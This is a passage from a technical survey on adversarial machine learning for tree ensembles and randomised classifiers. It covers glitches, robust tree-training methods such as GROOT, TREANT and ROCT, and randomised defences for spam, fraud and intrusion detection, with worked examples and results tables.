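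Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025), look for places where the output jumps and then jumps back as one feature increases slightly. For example, a fraud screen would have a glitch if it flagged payments of 860 and 870 but passed one of 865. Formally, a glitch is three inputs that differ in only one feature, where the output at the middle input is higher or lower than at both others. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs. If the outputs at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, the magnitude is 0.4/0.02 = 20.

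The purpose is to separate probable faults from ordinary decision boundaries. Every useful classifier has a boundary where its decision changes, and a small change can push a nearby input across it even if the boundary is in the right place. Chandra and colleagues checked around 2,200 test inputs in one published model and found 258 where a small change altered the decision. In 35 of these cases, the nearby training data contained both labels, so a change was to be expected. In 137 cases, all the nearby training data had the same label, and in 86 there were too few nearby examples to judge. The same test also found 34 glitches.

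They also found a glitch in a model they had trained to detect breast cancer. As one measure of cell deformity rose slightly, the predicted likelihood of malignancy fell sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this made no medical sense.

Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even if no tree is deeper than four levels. Chandra and colleagues search for glitches by extending the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues. Their version uses three copies of the variables because none of the three inputs is known in advance. The search finished within about an hour and a half for most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, and it found glitches in almost every model they examined.

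A single tree can produce a glitch if it tests the same feature twice, although the paper states that a glitch requires two different trees that test the same feature. With $x_1=0$, the toy tree's score rises from −2 to +1 as $x_0$ passes 1, then falls to −1 as $x_0$ passes 2.

An attacker can use a glitch only if his input falls near it. The search covers every combination of feature values, including many that no real message or payment would have. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not tested this, and they leave how to train an ensemble without glitches as an open question.

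## Training tree ensembles to resist evasion

Ordinary training puts each threshold in a tree wherever it best separates the training examples, without accounting for how close the examples lie to it. A tiny change may therefore move many of them across the threshold. One can harden an ensemble by adding altered examples to the training data or by changing how the algorithm chooses its thresholds.

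### Altered copies in every boosting round

Kantchelian and colleagues took the first approach, using a method called adversarial boosting to train boosted trees that tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. In each round, symbolic prediction makes one altered copy of each of the 11,876 training images, changing at most 28 of the 784 pixels to reduce the margin as far as it can. The algorithm grows the next tree on the originals and the copies together, then discards the copies. Over 1,000 rounds it uses more than 11 million altered images, but it never trains on more than 24,000 images at a time. The copies keep their original labels because changing 28 pixels isn't enough to make a 2 look like a 6 to a person.

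The hardened ensemble had a test error of 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary one. The difference is a single test image, which is too small to show that hardening improved accuracy, but the result does show that it did little harm. Hardening required deeper trees, with up to six levels instead of four.

Evading the hardened ensemble took more pixel changes than evading any of the seven other models, including the SVM that had previously come first. This gain is uncertain because the exact solver was still running after a day. Kantchelian and colleagues instead used the best evasion it had found after an hour, and a smaller one may exist. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, the hardened ensemble was easier to evade than the original. This loss is certain, because the distances for the original are exact and finding smaller evasions of the hardened ensemble would only increase the loss.

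A simple ensemble shows how both results can occur together. Suppose 100 one-test trees vote, each on a different pixel, and every pixel lies 0.01 from its threshold. An attacker who can set 28 pixels to any value flips at most 28 votes and fails. An attacker who can shift every pixel by 0.02 flips all 100. Training against the first attacker, an L0 attacker, tends to spread the ensemble's decision over many pixels. But it does not push the thresholds away from the data, because this attacker can cross any threshold. Evening out the weights of a linear classifier involves the same trade-off. A defender who hardens a classifier against one threat model therefore has to test it against the others that real attackers might use.

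*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) suggests another reason for the loss. Each altered copy affects only later trees, so the fragile trees from the early rounds stay in the final ensemble. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't explain why resistance to L0 changes improved while resistance to the others fell. Adversarial boosting also lacks RAD's guarantee because it discards old copies and never retrains old trees.

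### Thresholds with room on both sides

Chen and colleagues use robust splitting, which takes the attacker into account when choosing each test in a tree. Suppose an attacker can shift any feature by 0.1, and a tree has to separate ten training points. One feature separates them perfectly, but eight of the points lie within 0.1 of the threshold. Another feature misclassifies one point, but no points lie that close to its threshold. Ordinary training picks the first feature because it makes no errors, although the attacker can then cause eight. Robust splitting picks the second because the attacker can't add any errors to the existing one.

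Tree algorithms usually rate a split by a score $S$, such as the information gain, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the label. For a test of feature $j$ at threshold $\eta$, robust splitting uses the lowest score that the attacker can cause:

$$RS(j,\eta)=\min_{\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{for all } i} S\big(j,\eta,\{(x_i',y_i)\}\big).$$

The algorithm then picks the feature and threshold with the highest $RS$. The attacker can move only the points within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold across it, and Chen and colleagues call these points the ambiguity set. Each can end up on either side, so 20 ambiguous points allow about a million arrangements. The algorithm would have to search such arrangements for every possible threshold of every feature.

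The problem is easier for information gain, which depends only on how many points of each class fall on each side of the split. Ten malicious and ten benign points therefore give only 121 different outcomes. A split is useless if it divides both classes in the same proportion, so Chen and colleagues approximate the worst case by bringing the two proportions as close together as the ambiguous points allow.

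Boosted trees need another approximation, because every example has its own effect on the score. The boosting package XGBoost uses

$$S=\frac12\left[\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda}+\frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda}-\frac{(G_L+G_R)^2}{H_L+H_R+\lambda}\right]-\gamma .$$

Here $G$ and $H$ are the sums of the loss's first and second derivatives over the examples on the left or right, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ penalise large leaf values and extra leaves. Chen and colleagues calculate this score for four arrangements of the ambiguous points: all stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all switch sides. They use the lowest of the four scores in place of the true minimum, and this adds little to the training time.

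The table gives results for boosted trees. The last two columns show the average L-infinity change needed to evade each model. The MILP calculated this exactly except for web spam and the ten digits, where the figures come from an attack that only queries the model and may overestimate the change needed.

| Data | Shift assumed in training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, robust |
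|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.3 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.072 | 0.373 |
| Web spam | 0.05 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.024 | 0.049 |

In telling the digit 2 from 6, robust splitting made the L-infinity change needed for evasion about five times as large, whereas adversarial boosting had made it smaller. The benefit varies a lot between datasets. On cod-rna, a genetic dataset, accuracy fell by 8.5 points and the average change needed rose only from 0.034 to 0.054, far below the shift of 0.2 assumed in training. Robust splitting makes trees harder to evade, but it doesn't guarantee that they withstand the shift they were trained for.

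### The attacker's best arrangement

One reason is that the four arrangements can miss the worst one. Suppose five benign examples and one malicious example stay on each side of a threshold whatever the attacker does. Eight more malicious examples lie just to the right, where the attacker can move them across. All four arrangements put these eight on the same side. The attacker does more damage by putting four on each side, because both sides then contain five examples of each class and the test gives no information about the label.

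The Gini impurity, another common score, is $2p(1-p)$ for a group in which a share $p$ is malicious, so it is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. The size-weighted average over both sides is 0.40 when all eight examples are on one side and 0.50 when they divide evenly, so the four-case estimate makes a useless split look informative.

Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, calculate the worst arrangement directly. Let $L_0$ and $R_0$ be the numbers of benign examples on the left and right, $L_1$ and $R_1$ the malicious ones that the attacker can't move across, and $I_1$ the malicious ones that he can. If only malicious examples move, the impurity is highest when the attacker puts

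$$x'=\frac{L_0}{L_0+R_0}\,(L_1+R_1+I_1)-L_1$$

of the movable examples on the left. In the example, this is 5/10 × 10 − 1 = 4. If the formula gives a fraction, the algorithm tries the whole numbers on either side, and it limits the result to the range from 0 to $I_1$. The formula works because the impurity is a concave function of the number moved, so it has no second, higher peak elsewhere. When benign examples can move too, a whole line of arrangements is equally bad, and the algorithm chooses the one closest to where the examples already are.

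Vos and Verwer use this calculation in GROOT, a tree-growing algorithm. GROOT tries more thresholds than ordinary training does, because the worst case changes whenever an example comes within the attacker's reach. For an example at 3.3 that the attacker can shift by 0.2, it tries thresholds at 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5. After choosing a split, it moves the worst-case number of examples across the threshold and grows the next level of the tree from the resulting groups.

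The defender can limit how far each feature can move in each direction, such as (0, ∞) for a feature that the attacker can only increase. The defender can also let only malicious examples move, which suits spam filtering better than letting all examples move. The setting $\rho$ is the share of attackers expected to disguise their inputs. With $\rho=0.2$ and ten malicious examples in reach, GROOT treats only two as able to move. Limiting the number that can move gives up some protection for better accuracy on unaltered inputs.

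Separate limits can reflect that some changes are harder than others. A phisher can easily lengthen a web address but can't make his newly registered domain look old. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains trees with limits based on how hard each change is for the attacker. The difficulty may differ between features, and between raising and lowering a feature. Such limits describe a phisher better than a single $\varepsilon$ does, but someone has to estimate the difficulty of each change for each application. Independent limits also let the attacker change every feature to its limit at once, even if he could manage only one or two of these changes.

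### When a new split helps the attacker

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, give the attacker a budget that all his changes share. They describe each possible change by a rule, for instance

$$[5,20]\;\xrightarrow[\;1\;]{\;\text{links}\;}\;[-3,0].$$

This rule lets a spammer whose message has between 5 and 20 links remove up to 3 of them at a cost of 1. With a budget of 2, he can apply it twice and cut 12 links to 6. If his message has 6 links and he removes 3, he can't apply the rule again because 3 is below the minimum of 5. Rules can also allow changes in only one direction or apply to categorical features, and norms don't express either of these well.

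For each possible test, TREANT sorts the training examples into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those whose side depends on the attacker. Call these sets $D_l$, $D_r$ and $D_u$. If the two leaves predict $\hat y_l$ and $\hat y_r$, the loss under attack is

$$\sum_{D_l}\ell(\hat y_l,y)+\sum_{D_r}\ell(\hat y_r,y)+\sum_{D_u}\max\{\ell(\hat y_l,y),\,\ell(\hat y_r,y)\}.$$

This objective is convex in the two predictions if $\ell$ is convex, so a numerical solver can find the best pair of predictions without listing the attacker's arrangements. Robust splitting with four cases first picks an arrangement and then fits the leaves to it, whereas TREANT does both together.

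Even computing the exact worst case for each split isn't enough, because a tree grows one split at a time and the attacker sees the finished tree. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this using the squared error on seven training examples with target values −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker can move only the example with target 0 across the threshold.

| Tree | Left leaf | Right side | Attacker's best choice for the third example | Loss under attack |
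|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1 | 2 | move it right | 5 |
| Robust split | −1.5 | 1.6 | move it right | 3.7 |
| Right side split again | −1.5 | 1 and 2 | leave it on the left | 3.75 |
| Right side split again, with constraint | −1.5 | 1.5 and 2 | either | 3 |

The robust split assumes that the attacker moves the third example to the right. Growing the tree deeper on that side improves the prediction for the moved example from 1.6 to 1, but the attacker then stops moving it, because the left leaf's error of 1.5 is now larger. The deeper tree is therefore slightly worse under attack than the shallower one.

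TREANT prevents this with a property called attack invariance. If the attacker can send an example down either side of a split, later splits must not make the route assumed in training cause less error than the other route. In the example above, this keeps the new leaf at 1.5 or higher, so both routes cause the same error and the loss under attack falls to 3. The algorithm passes these constraints down as the tree grows.

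Calzavara and colleagues report that, on three public datasets, forests of TREANT trees beat earlier defences by about 10% to 20% under the strongest attack. They measured this by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious input above a random benign one. They also found robust splitting easier to evade than adversarial boosting.

Vos and Verwer found a much smaller difference. They trained single trees with at most four levels on 14 datasets and let an attacker shift every feature by 0.1. Exact robust accuracy averaged 56% for ordinary trees, 75% for robust splitting, and 77% for both GROOT and TREANT. On Spambase, it was 34% for ordinary trees, 84% for robust splitting and TREANT, and 87% for GROOT.

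Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the attackers. Vos and Verwer's attacker can shift every feature equally in both directions, the case robust splitting was designed for, while Calzavara and colleagues modelled attackers with rules and a budget. Vos and Verwer also had to change TREANT to use each rule only once per feature, because early tests without this change gave poor results. TREANT's main drawback is its training time, which can grow exponentially with the number of rules. GROOT was about 100 times faster in Vos and Verwer's tests.

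### How much better the best tree would be

All these algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose the best split at each step and never reconsider it. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) instead search for the best whole tree, using a group of methods called ROCT. Finding the best tree is NP-complete even without an attacker, so an exact search can take a very long time.

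ROCT minimises the number of training errors under attack. This makes the attacker's part of the problem simple, since he succeeds with an example exactly when at least one leaf within his reach has the wrong label. Let $e_i$, $r_{it}$ and $m_{it}$ be yes/no variables: $e_i$ is 1 if example $i$ counts as an error, $r_{it}$ if the attacker can move it to leaf $t$, and $m_{it}$ if that leaf has the wrong label for it. One can then replace the attacker's maximisation with the constraints

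$$e_i\;\ge\; r_{it}+m_{it}-1\qquad\text{for every leaf } t$$

and minimise the sum of the $e_i$. The two-level problem thus becomes a single minimisation. Vos and Verwer write it both as a MILP and as a maximum satisfiability problem, which asks for yes/no values that satisfy as many conditions as possible.

They also calculate a limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier, tree-based or not. If an attacker can give a malicious and a benign example the same feature vector, no classifier can label both correctly under attack. The limit comes from finding the largest set of such pairs in which no example appears twice, a problem known as maximum bipartite matching. Any classifier makes at least one error on each pair in the set, so if ten examples contain three separate pairs, robust accuracy on them can't exceed 70%.

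In Vos and Verwer's experiments, the existing greedy methods came close to the best possible scores. This suggests that a better search for single trees would improve scores only slightly, although the same may not be true for large ensembles. If even the best possible rule would do badly under attack, the defender needs features that the attacker can't change so easily, or a more realistic threat model.

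### Bounds for a whole boosted ensemble

GROOT and TREANT harden each tree separately, but a boosted ensemble's decision depends on the sum of all its trees. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) train by minimising bounds on the whole ensemble's worst-case loss.

For stumps, the worst case is exact, because an L-infinity attacker can choose the worst value of each feature separately. If one groups the stumps by feature, so that the ensemble's score is $F(x)=\sum_j F_j(x_j)$, then

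$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,F(x+\delta)=\sum_j\;\min_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon} y\,F_j(x_j+\delta_j).$$

Each $F_j$ changes only at its thresholds, so it takes only a few values within the attacker's reach. Suppose a malicious input has a feature at 0.5 that the attacker can shift by up to 0.1. One stump gives +1 if the feature is above 0.45 and −1 otherwise. Another gives +0.6 if the feature is at most 0.55 and −0.6 otherwise. Their sum, $F_j$, starts at 1.6, and the attacker can lower it to a minimum of −0.4 by moving the feature below 0.45. If the other features contribute at least 1 under every allowed change, the total score stays at 0.6 or above and no attack within the limit works.

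Deeper trees test several features, so this grouping no longer works. But adding up the worst leaf within reach in each tree still gives a lower bound on the margin:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,F(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\sum_t\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,f_t(x+\delta),$$

where $f_t$ is the output of tree $t$. As in verification, the bound can be too pessimistic if those leaves don't overlap. With the two stumps and the contribution of 1 from the other features, it is −0.6 instead of the true 0.6, so it would fail to prove that this input is safe. Its advantage is that it is easy to update. When boosting adds a tree, the algorithm only has to add that tree's worst reachable leaf to the running total for each example. Training can therefore choose every new tree to lower the bound on the loss, which also takes account of the earlier trees.

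### The methods on the same data

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos compared most of these methods in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025). They trained ensembles on six datasets, using at most 10,000 examples from each, and tuned every method for both ordinary and robust accuracy. For each dataset, they chose an L-infinity limit at which an ordinary random forest would lose about a tenth of its correct predictions. The table gives median robust accuracy and the time to train the final model, excluding tuning, on two of the datasets. Ionosphere contains 351 radar measurements, and the fraud data come from a public competition. The comparison did not include the two methods at the bottom of the table.

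| Method | Attacker assumed in training | Guarantee | Ionosphere | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | none | none | 83%, 0.15 s | 10%, 0.3 s |
| Robust splitting, random forest | L-infinity | none | 88%, 0.28 s | 73%, 2.2 s |
| Robust splitting, boosted trees | L-infinity | none | 80%, 0.29 s | 41%, 3.1 s |
| GROOT, random forest | separate limits per feature | worst case of each split, up to rounding | 92%, 0.53 s | 76%, 2.5 s |
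| TREANT, random forest | rules with a shared budget | later splits open no better attack on the training data | 88%, 2,905 s | did not finish |
| Provably robust boosting | L-infinity | bound on the ensemble's worst-case loss | 90%, 36 s | 78%, 2,823 s |
| Adversarial boosting | L0 | none | – | – |
| ROCT, single tree | set by the user | fewest training errors under attack | – | – |

On the fraud data, every method that finished was between 74% and 78% accurate without an attack, so ordinary accuracy does not show how the methods differ under attack. Provably robust boosting had or tied for the highest robust accuracy on four of the six datasets. On the larger datasets, it took hundreds of times as long to train as GROOT, for a gain of one or two points. Gerlach and colleagues consider GROOT and random forests with robust splitting the most efficient choices.

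The ordinary forest's 10% on the fraud data is surprisingly low. Gerlach and colleagues chose the limit, a shift of only 0.00015, so that such a forest would lose about a tenth of its correct predictions, but this one lost nearly nine tenths. Two ordinary forests trained on the same data can evidently differ greatly in how easy they are to evade.

Hardening made little difference on the wine, German credit and census income datasets, where GROOT and forests with robust splitting were within about two points of an ordinary forest tuned for robustness. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can look robust by predicting the more common class for most inputs, since no attack changes a prediction that hardly depends on the input. They suspect this happened with some ordinary boosted trees on the fraud data.

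Adding random noise to the training data was a poor substitute for worst-case training, because random shifts rarely include the most damaging one. On German credit data, training with noise gave the highest ordinary accuracy, 78%, but its robust accuracy was 50%, below the ordinary forest's 70%.

A defender who tunes a model for robustness has to train and verify every version he tries. The forests that trained fastest, those with GROOT or robust splitting, took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Provably robust boosting took about a tenth as long to verify as to train, but it trained so slowly that the two steps together usually still took longer than for those forests.

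### Augmenting security classifiers with black-box attacks

A simpler version of data augmentation, the idea behind adversarial boosting, works with standard software. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tried it on random forests and XGBoost models that detect phishing addresses and network intrusions. They altered training examples with Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the classifier's loss. They then added altered copies equal in number to a quarter of the training set and retrained the model. Square Attack needs only the model's output, so a defender can use it without knowing how the trees work.

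They summarise robustness by an index, the average accuracy under attack as the permitted shift of each feature rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. The index depends heavily on the attack. For XGBoost on the phishing data, the index was 0.98 against ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes from small changes to the input, and 0.36 against Square Attack. A defender who tested only with ZOO would have concluded that this model needed no hardening. Since the slope of a tree ensemble is zero almost everywhere, ZOO changes the input almost at random. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference on these data.

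In the augmentation experiment, XGBoost's index against Square Attack on the phishing data rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while accuracy without an attack fell by 0.1 points. On the UNSW-NB15 network traffic data, the index rose by 0.075. It also rose by 0.045 against ZOO and by 0.081 against a third attack, although neither was used to make the training copies. This is some evidence that the model learned more than how to recognise Square Attack.

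The same procedure made the random forest on the phishing data easier to evade, lowering its index from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarev think copies with shifts of up to 0.3 standard deviations were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust, and they recommend choosing the size of the shifts by validation. The random forest on the network traffic improved from 0.184 to 0.340 but was still of little use under attack, with an accuracy of 32% at a shift of 0.167 standard deviations and 7% at 0.3.

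These numbers come from 300 test examples and 150 queries per attack, so a longer search or an exact method might find more evasions, before or after hardening. The altered inputs may also be impossible to produce. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the 48 phishing features as having two or three possible values. The two values of a yes/no feature lie at least two standard deviations apart, so a shift of 0.3 can only produce a value in between, which no web address has. If the software puts a threshold close to one of the real values, such an input can cross it and count as an evasion. Part of the gain on the phishing data may therefore be protection against inputs that no phisher could send.

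## When choosing the classifier or threshold at random helps

Nearly all the classifiers described so far always give the same answer for the same input, so a disguise that works once will work again. A randomised classifier gives each input a probability of being flagged instead of a fixed label. For example, the defender might keep two spam filters and toss a coin to choose which one checks each message. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows both filters and the probability of each, but has to send his message before the defender tosses the coin.

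Suppose filter A gives "cash" a weight of 2 and "winner" a weight of 1, and filter B swaps these two weights. Both filters give "meeting" a weight of −1.5 and have an offset of −1.2. The spammer's ideal message is "cash winner".

| Message sent | Changes | Score under A | Score under B | Chance of passing an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cash, winner | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0% |
| winner | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 50% |
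| cash | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 50% |
| cash, winner, meeting | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% |
| neither spam word | 2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 100% |

A spammer who can make one change can always get past filter A by dropping "cash", or past filter B by dropping "winner". If the defender picks a filter by a fair coin toss for each message, no single change works more than half the time. If the defender used filter A for 70% of messages, the spammer would drop "cash" and get through 70% of the time, so an even split is best here. A spammer who can make two changes drops both words and gets past either filter, so choosing at random doesn't help.

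### What the attacker can learn about a random choice

An attacker who observes enough decisions can usually learn a fixed classifier. If the defender instead chooses between two classifiers, using the first with probability $p$, Vorobeychik and Li show that some uncertainty remains however long the attacker watches. The single classifier that best predicts the defender's decisions is still wrong with probability

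$$\Delta\,\min(p,\,1-p),$$

where $\Delta$ is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. With $\Delta=10\%$ and an even mix, this is 5%. But accurate classifiers rarely disagree. If each is wrong on 2% of inputs, they disagree on at most 4%, and the attacker's error is at most 2%.

In a test on Enron emails, Vorobeychik and Li split the words into two sets and trained one classifier on each. Switching between the two made the defender's decisions much harder to predict when training data were scarce. With more data, the two classifiers became more alike and switching helped less.

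They then worked out the best $p$ for two kinds of attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker prepares an input that is certain to evade one classifier and evades the other with probability $1-\Delta$. He aims at whichever classifier the defender uses more often. The defender therefore does best to use each classifier half the time, even if one is much more accurate than the other. The attack then succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$, which is 98% if $\Delta$ is 4%.

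The calculation assumes that the classifiers disagree about disguised inputs as rarely as about ordinary ones. Under that assumption randomising hardly seems worthwhile, and Vorobeychik and Li point out the strange implication that more accurate classifiers do worse under attack. But filters A and B might agree on nearly all ordinary mail, yet they disagree on both of the disguises that fool one of them with a single change. The defender needs classifiers that disagree about disguised inputs, which $\Delta$ does not measure.

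An indiscriminate attack affects many inputs at once, with little regard to how a particular classifier treats each one. Adding a less accurate classifier then usually increases errors, so the defender should normally use the better one alone. Mixing the two can help when the better classifier is also much easier to attack, because choosing between them with equal probability can lead the attacker to target the less accurate one. Vorobeychik and Li consider ordinary spam closer to an indiscriminate attack, and spear phishing (fraudulent mail aimed at a particular victim) closer to a targeted one.

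### Drawing the threshold at random

A defender with only one classifier can still randomise its threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but flags more benign inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, and each threshold gives one point on the curve, called an operating point. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) studies a defender who draws an operating point at random and an attacker who chooses how intensively to attack.

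Suppose an intruder is guessing passwords on a server. He gains 1 for each guess per second if he goes undetected, and loses 2 if he is detected. If the defender always flags more than 10 guesses per second, the intruder can make exactly 10 without being detected. If the defender instead lowers the limit to 4 with probability $q$, the intruder can make 4 guesses safely, or make 10 for an expected gain of $10(1-q)-2q$. When $q$ is above one half, the slower attack gives him more. The defender can therefore hold him to 4 guesses per second by using the strict limit, which raises many false alarms, only slightly more than half the time. If the intruder loses 8 when detected, slightly more than a third of the time is enough.

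Lisý and colleagues calculated the best probabilities of choosing each threshold for 34 ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system. When the attacker knew the probabilities before choosing an attack, randomising cut the defender's expected cost by 5% to 20% (15% on average) compared with the best fixed threshold. When both sides chose at the same time, the reduction was 0.5% to 14% (9% on average). Announcing the probabilities helps the defender because the attacker then knows that a strong attack will not be worthwhile.

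These savings depend on assumed costs and on attackers who respond perfectly. In one example, the attacker cut the intensity of his attacks by more than half. But 13.5% of the time, the defender used a threshold that flags nearly 80% of benign events, which is more alarms than most security teams could investigate.

Lisý and colleagues also warn against assuming that a dip in a ROC curve can be filled by switching at random between the thresholds on either side. Engineers often assume this because switching gives the right average rates of detections and false alarms. But an adaptive attacker will choose an intensity that suits one of those two thresholds, so the defender's losses may be quite different from those calculated from the filled-in curve.

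### Attackers whose aims the defender does not know

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, allow the defender any classifier at all. The defender faces several types of attacker and knows how common each type is, but not which one sent a given input. An attacker of type $i$ gains $g_i(v)$ if input $v$ gets through and loses $l_i(v)$ if the defender flags it. If the defender flags $v$ with probability $\pi$, he expects to gain $g_i(v)-\pi\,(g_i(v)+l_i(v))$. To hold every type to an expected gain of at most $G_i$, the defender needs

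$$\pi_G(v)=\max\Big\{0,\;\max_i\frac{g_i(v)-G_i}{g_i(v)+l_i(v)}\Big\}.$$

Flagging with exactly this probability causes the fewest false alarms for the chosen limits. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the defender's best strategy always has this form, so training only has to find one number $G_i$ for each type of attacker, however many features there are. They find these numbers with a linear program on a sample of labelled data. For each input, the defender draws a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and flags the input if $\pi_G(v)$ is at least that threshold.

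In their example, a card fraudster gains the amount $A$ of a payment that gets through and loses nothing if the bank blocks it. The formula then gives a blocking probability of $1-G/A$ for payments above $G$. With $G$ at €70, the bank blocks half of all €140 payments and 90% of €700 payments, and the fraudster can't expect to gain more than €70 from any payment. To hold him to the same gain with a fixed rule, the bank would have to block every payment above €70.

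Roussillon and Loiseau trained this rule on 284,807 European card payments. At the lowest cost per false alarm, it blocked about 90% of €700 payments. When the cost was about twelve times as high, it blocked about 10%. They replaced the real frauds in the data with calculated ones, so the results illustrate the rule but do not measure how much fraud it would prevent. The bank also has to know what each type of fraudster would gain or lose, which is hard if their aims are unclear.

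### Random weights in a linear classifier

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) randomises the weights of a linear SVM. It extends an earlier game by Brückner and colleagues in which the learner and the sender move at the same time. In the extended game, the learner chooses a mean and a variance for each weight, and the sender chooses a mean and a variance for each feature of the altered inputs. Each side minimises its own expected loss, and training searches for an equilibrium.

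Rota Bulò and colleagues compared this randomised SVM with an ordinary SVM, the SVM from Brückner and colleagues' game, and Teo and colleagues' worst-case SVM. They increased the number or size of the attacker's changes step by step and measured the share of attacks each classifier detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of benign inputs.

| Data | Attacker's changes | Result for the randomised SVM |
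|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 1 or 3 | any pixels, L2 limit | about as robust as Brückner and colleagues' SVM |
| MNIST digits, 6 or 7 | any pixels, L2 limit | about as robust as Teo and colleagues' SVM |
| TREC 2007 email, 1,000 words | add or remove words | more robust than the ordinary SVM and Brückner and colleagues' |
| PDF files, 114 keywords | add keywords only | as for email, but detects slightly less without an attack |

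On email and PDF files, Teo and colleagues' SVM, which is not randomised, also resisted the attacks better than the ordinary SVM. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute both results on email to more evenly distributed weights. The simulated attacker also had perfect knowledge of the classifier, so unpredictability probably contributed little. Rota Bulò and colleagues do not determine how much of the robustness comes from randomisation itself.

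### Randomised neural networks and a stronger attack

Random defences for image classifiers have often failed once someone attacked them properly. One defence resized each image at random and padded it with a random border. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defeated it by searching for a change to the image that works on average over the possible sizes and borders. The defence's designers had said that an attack covering all these combinations was computationally impossible.

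In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) gave randomisation a firmer basis by analysing a game in which the attacker is penalised slightly for each input he changes, or for the size of the change. They prove that no fixed classifier and attack are best replies to each other in this game, because retraining against the current best attack always makes a different attack better. They also prove that the defender can improve on the score of any fixed classifier by choosing at random between it and a second classifier, which is the best reply to the optimal attack on the first.

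They tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The first network had ordinary adversarial training and classified 80% of the images. The second, trained on images altered to fool the first, classified the other 20%. On unaltered images, the pair was 80% accurate, compared with 83% for a single adversarially trained network. Under attack, the pair was 55% accurate, compared with 42% for the single network.

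That attack was evidently too weak. If the first network in the pair is as robust as the single one, an attacker who targets only the first network leaves it correct on 42% of images. Even if the second network made no mistakes, the pair's accuracy would then be 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%, which is below the reported figure.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explain that the problem was the attack, which followed the slope of the two networks' average loss. For linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking a single combined classifier that may not be in the ensemble. Suppose an input lies 0.9 from each of two boundaries that meet at a right angle, and the attacker can move it by 1 in the L2 norm. The average loss rises fastest along the diagonal, but moving that way brings the input only 0.71 closer to each boundary and fools neither classifier.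 Moving straight towards one boundary instead fools that classifier, so the attack succeeds half the time.

Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers from the most to the least frequently used. At each step it adjusts the current change to the input to fool the next classifier, and keeps the adjustment unless the ensemble's expected accuracy rises. When the classifiers are linear and all label the original input correctly, ARC always finds a successful change if one exists. On CIFAR-10, with five network designs, it reduced the accuracy of Pinot and colleagues' kind of ensemble below that of a single adversarially trained network. Every change that ARC finds is a real evasion, so this result settles the dispute over the measured gain, but it doesn't refute the theorem about mixing.

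Another approach is to mix existing defences. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) lists known attacks and defences, tabulates how each defence performs against each attack, and finds the best mixture with a linear program. The mixture is optimal only against the listed attacks, so a new one such as ARC could still defeat it. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues' random ensemble also needs testing against attacks like ARC.

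### When a fixed rule does as well

Whether randomisation helps depends partly on which fixed classifiers the defender could use instead. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with inputs on a line. Half of the inputs are benign and lie at 0. The other half are malicious and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input, including benign ones, by up to 1. One classifier flags only inputs below −0.5, and the other flags only those above 0.5.

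The attacker causes an error on every input against either classifier alone. Against an even mix of the two, he still hides all the malicious inputs at 0, but he can get a benign input flagged only half the time, so the error rate falls from 100% to 75%. However, a third classifier that flags nothing does better than the mix, with an error rate of 50%.

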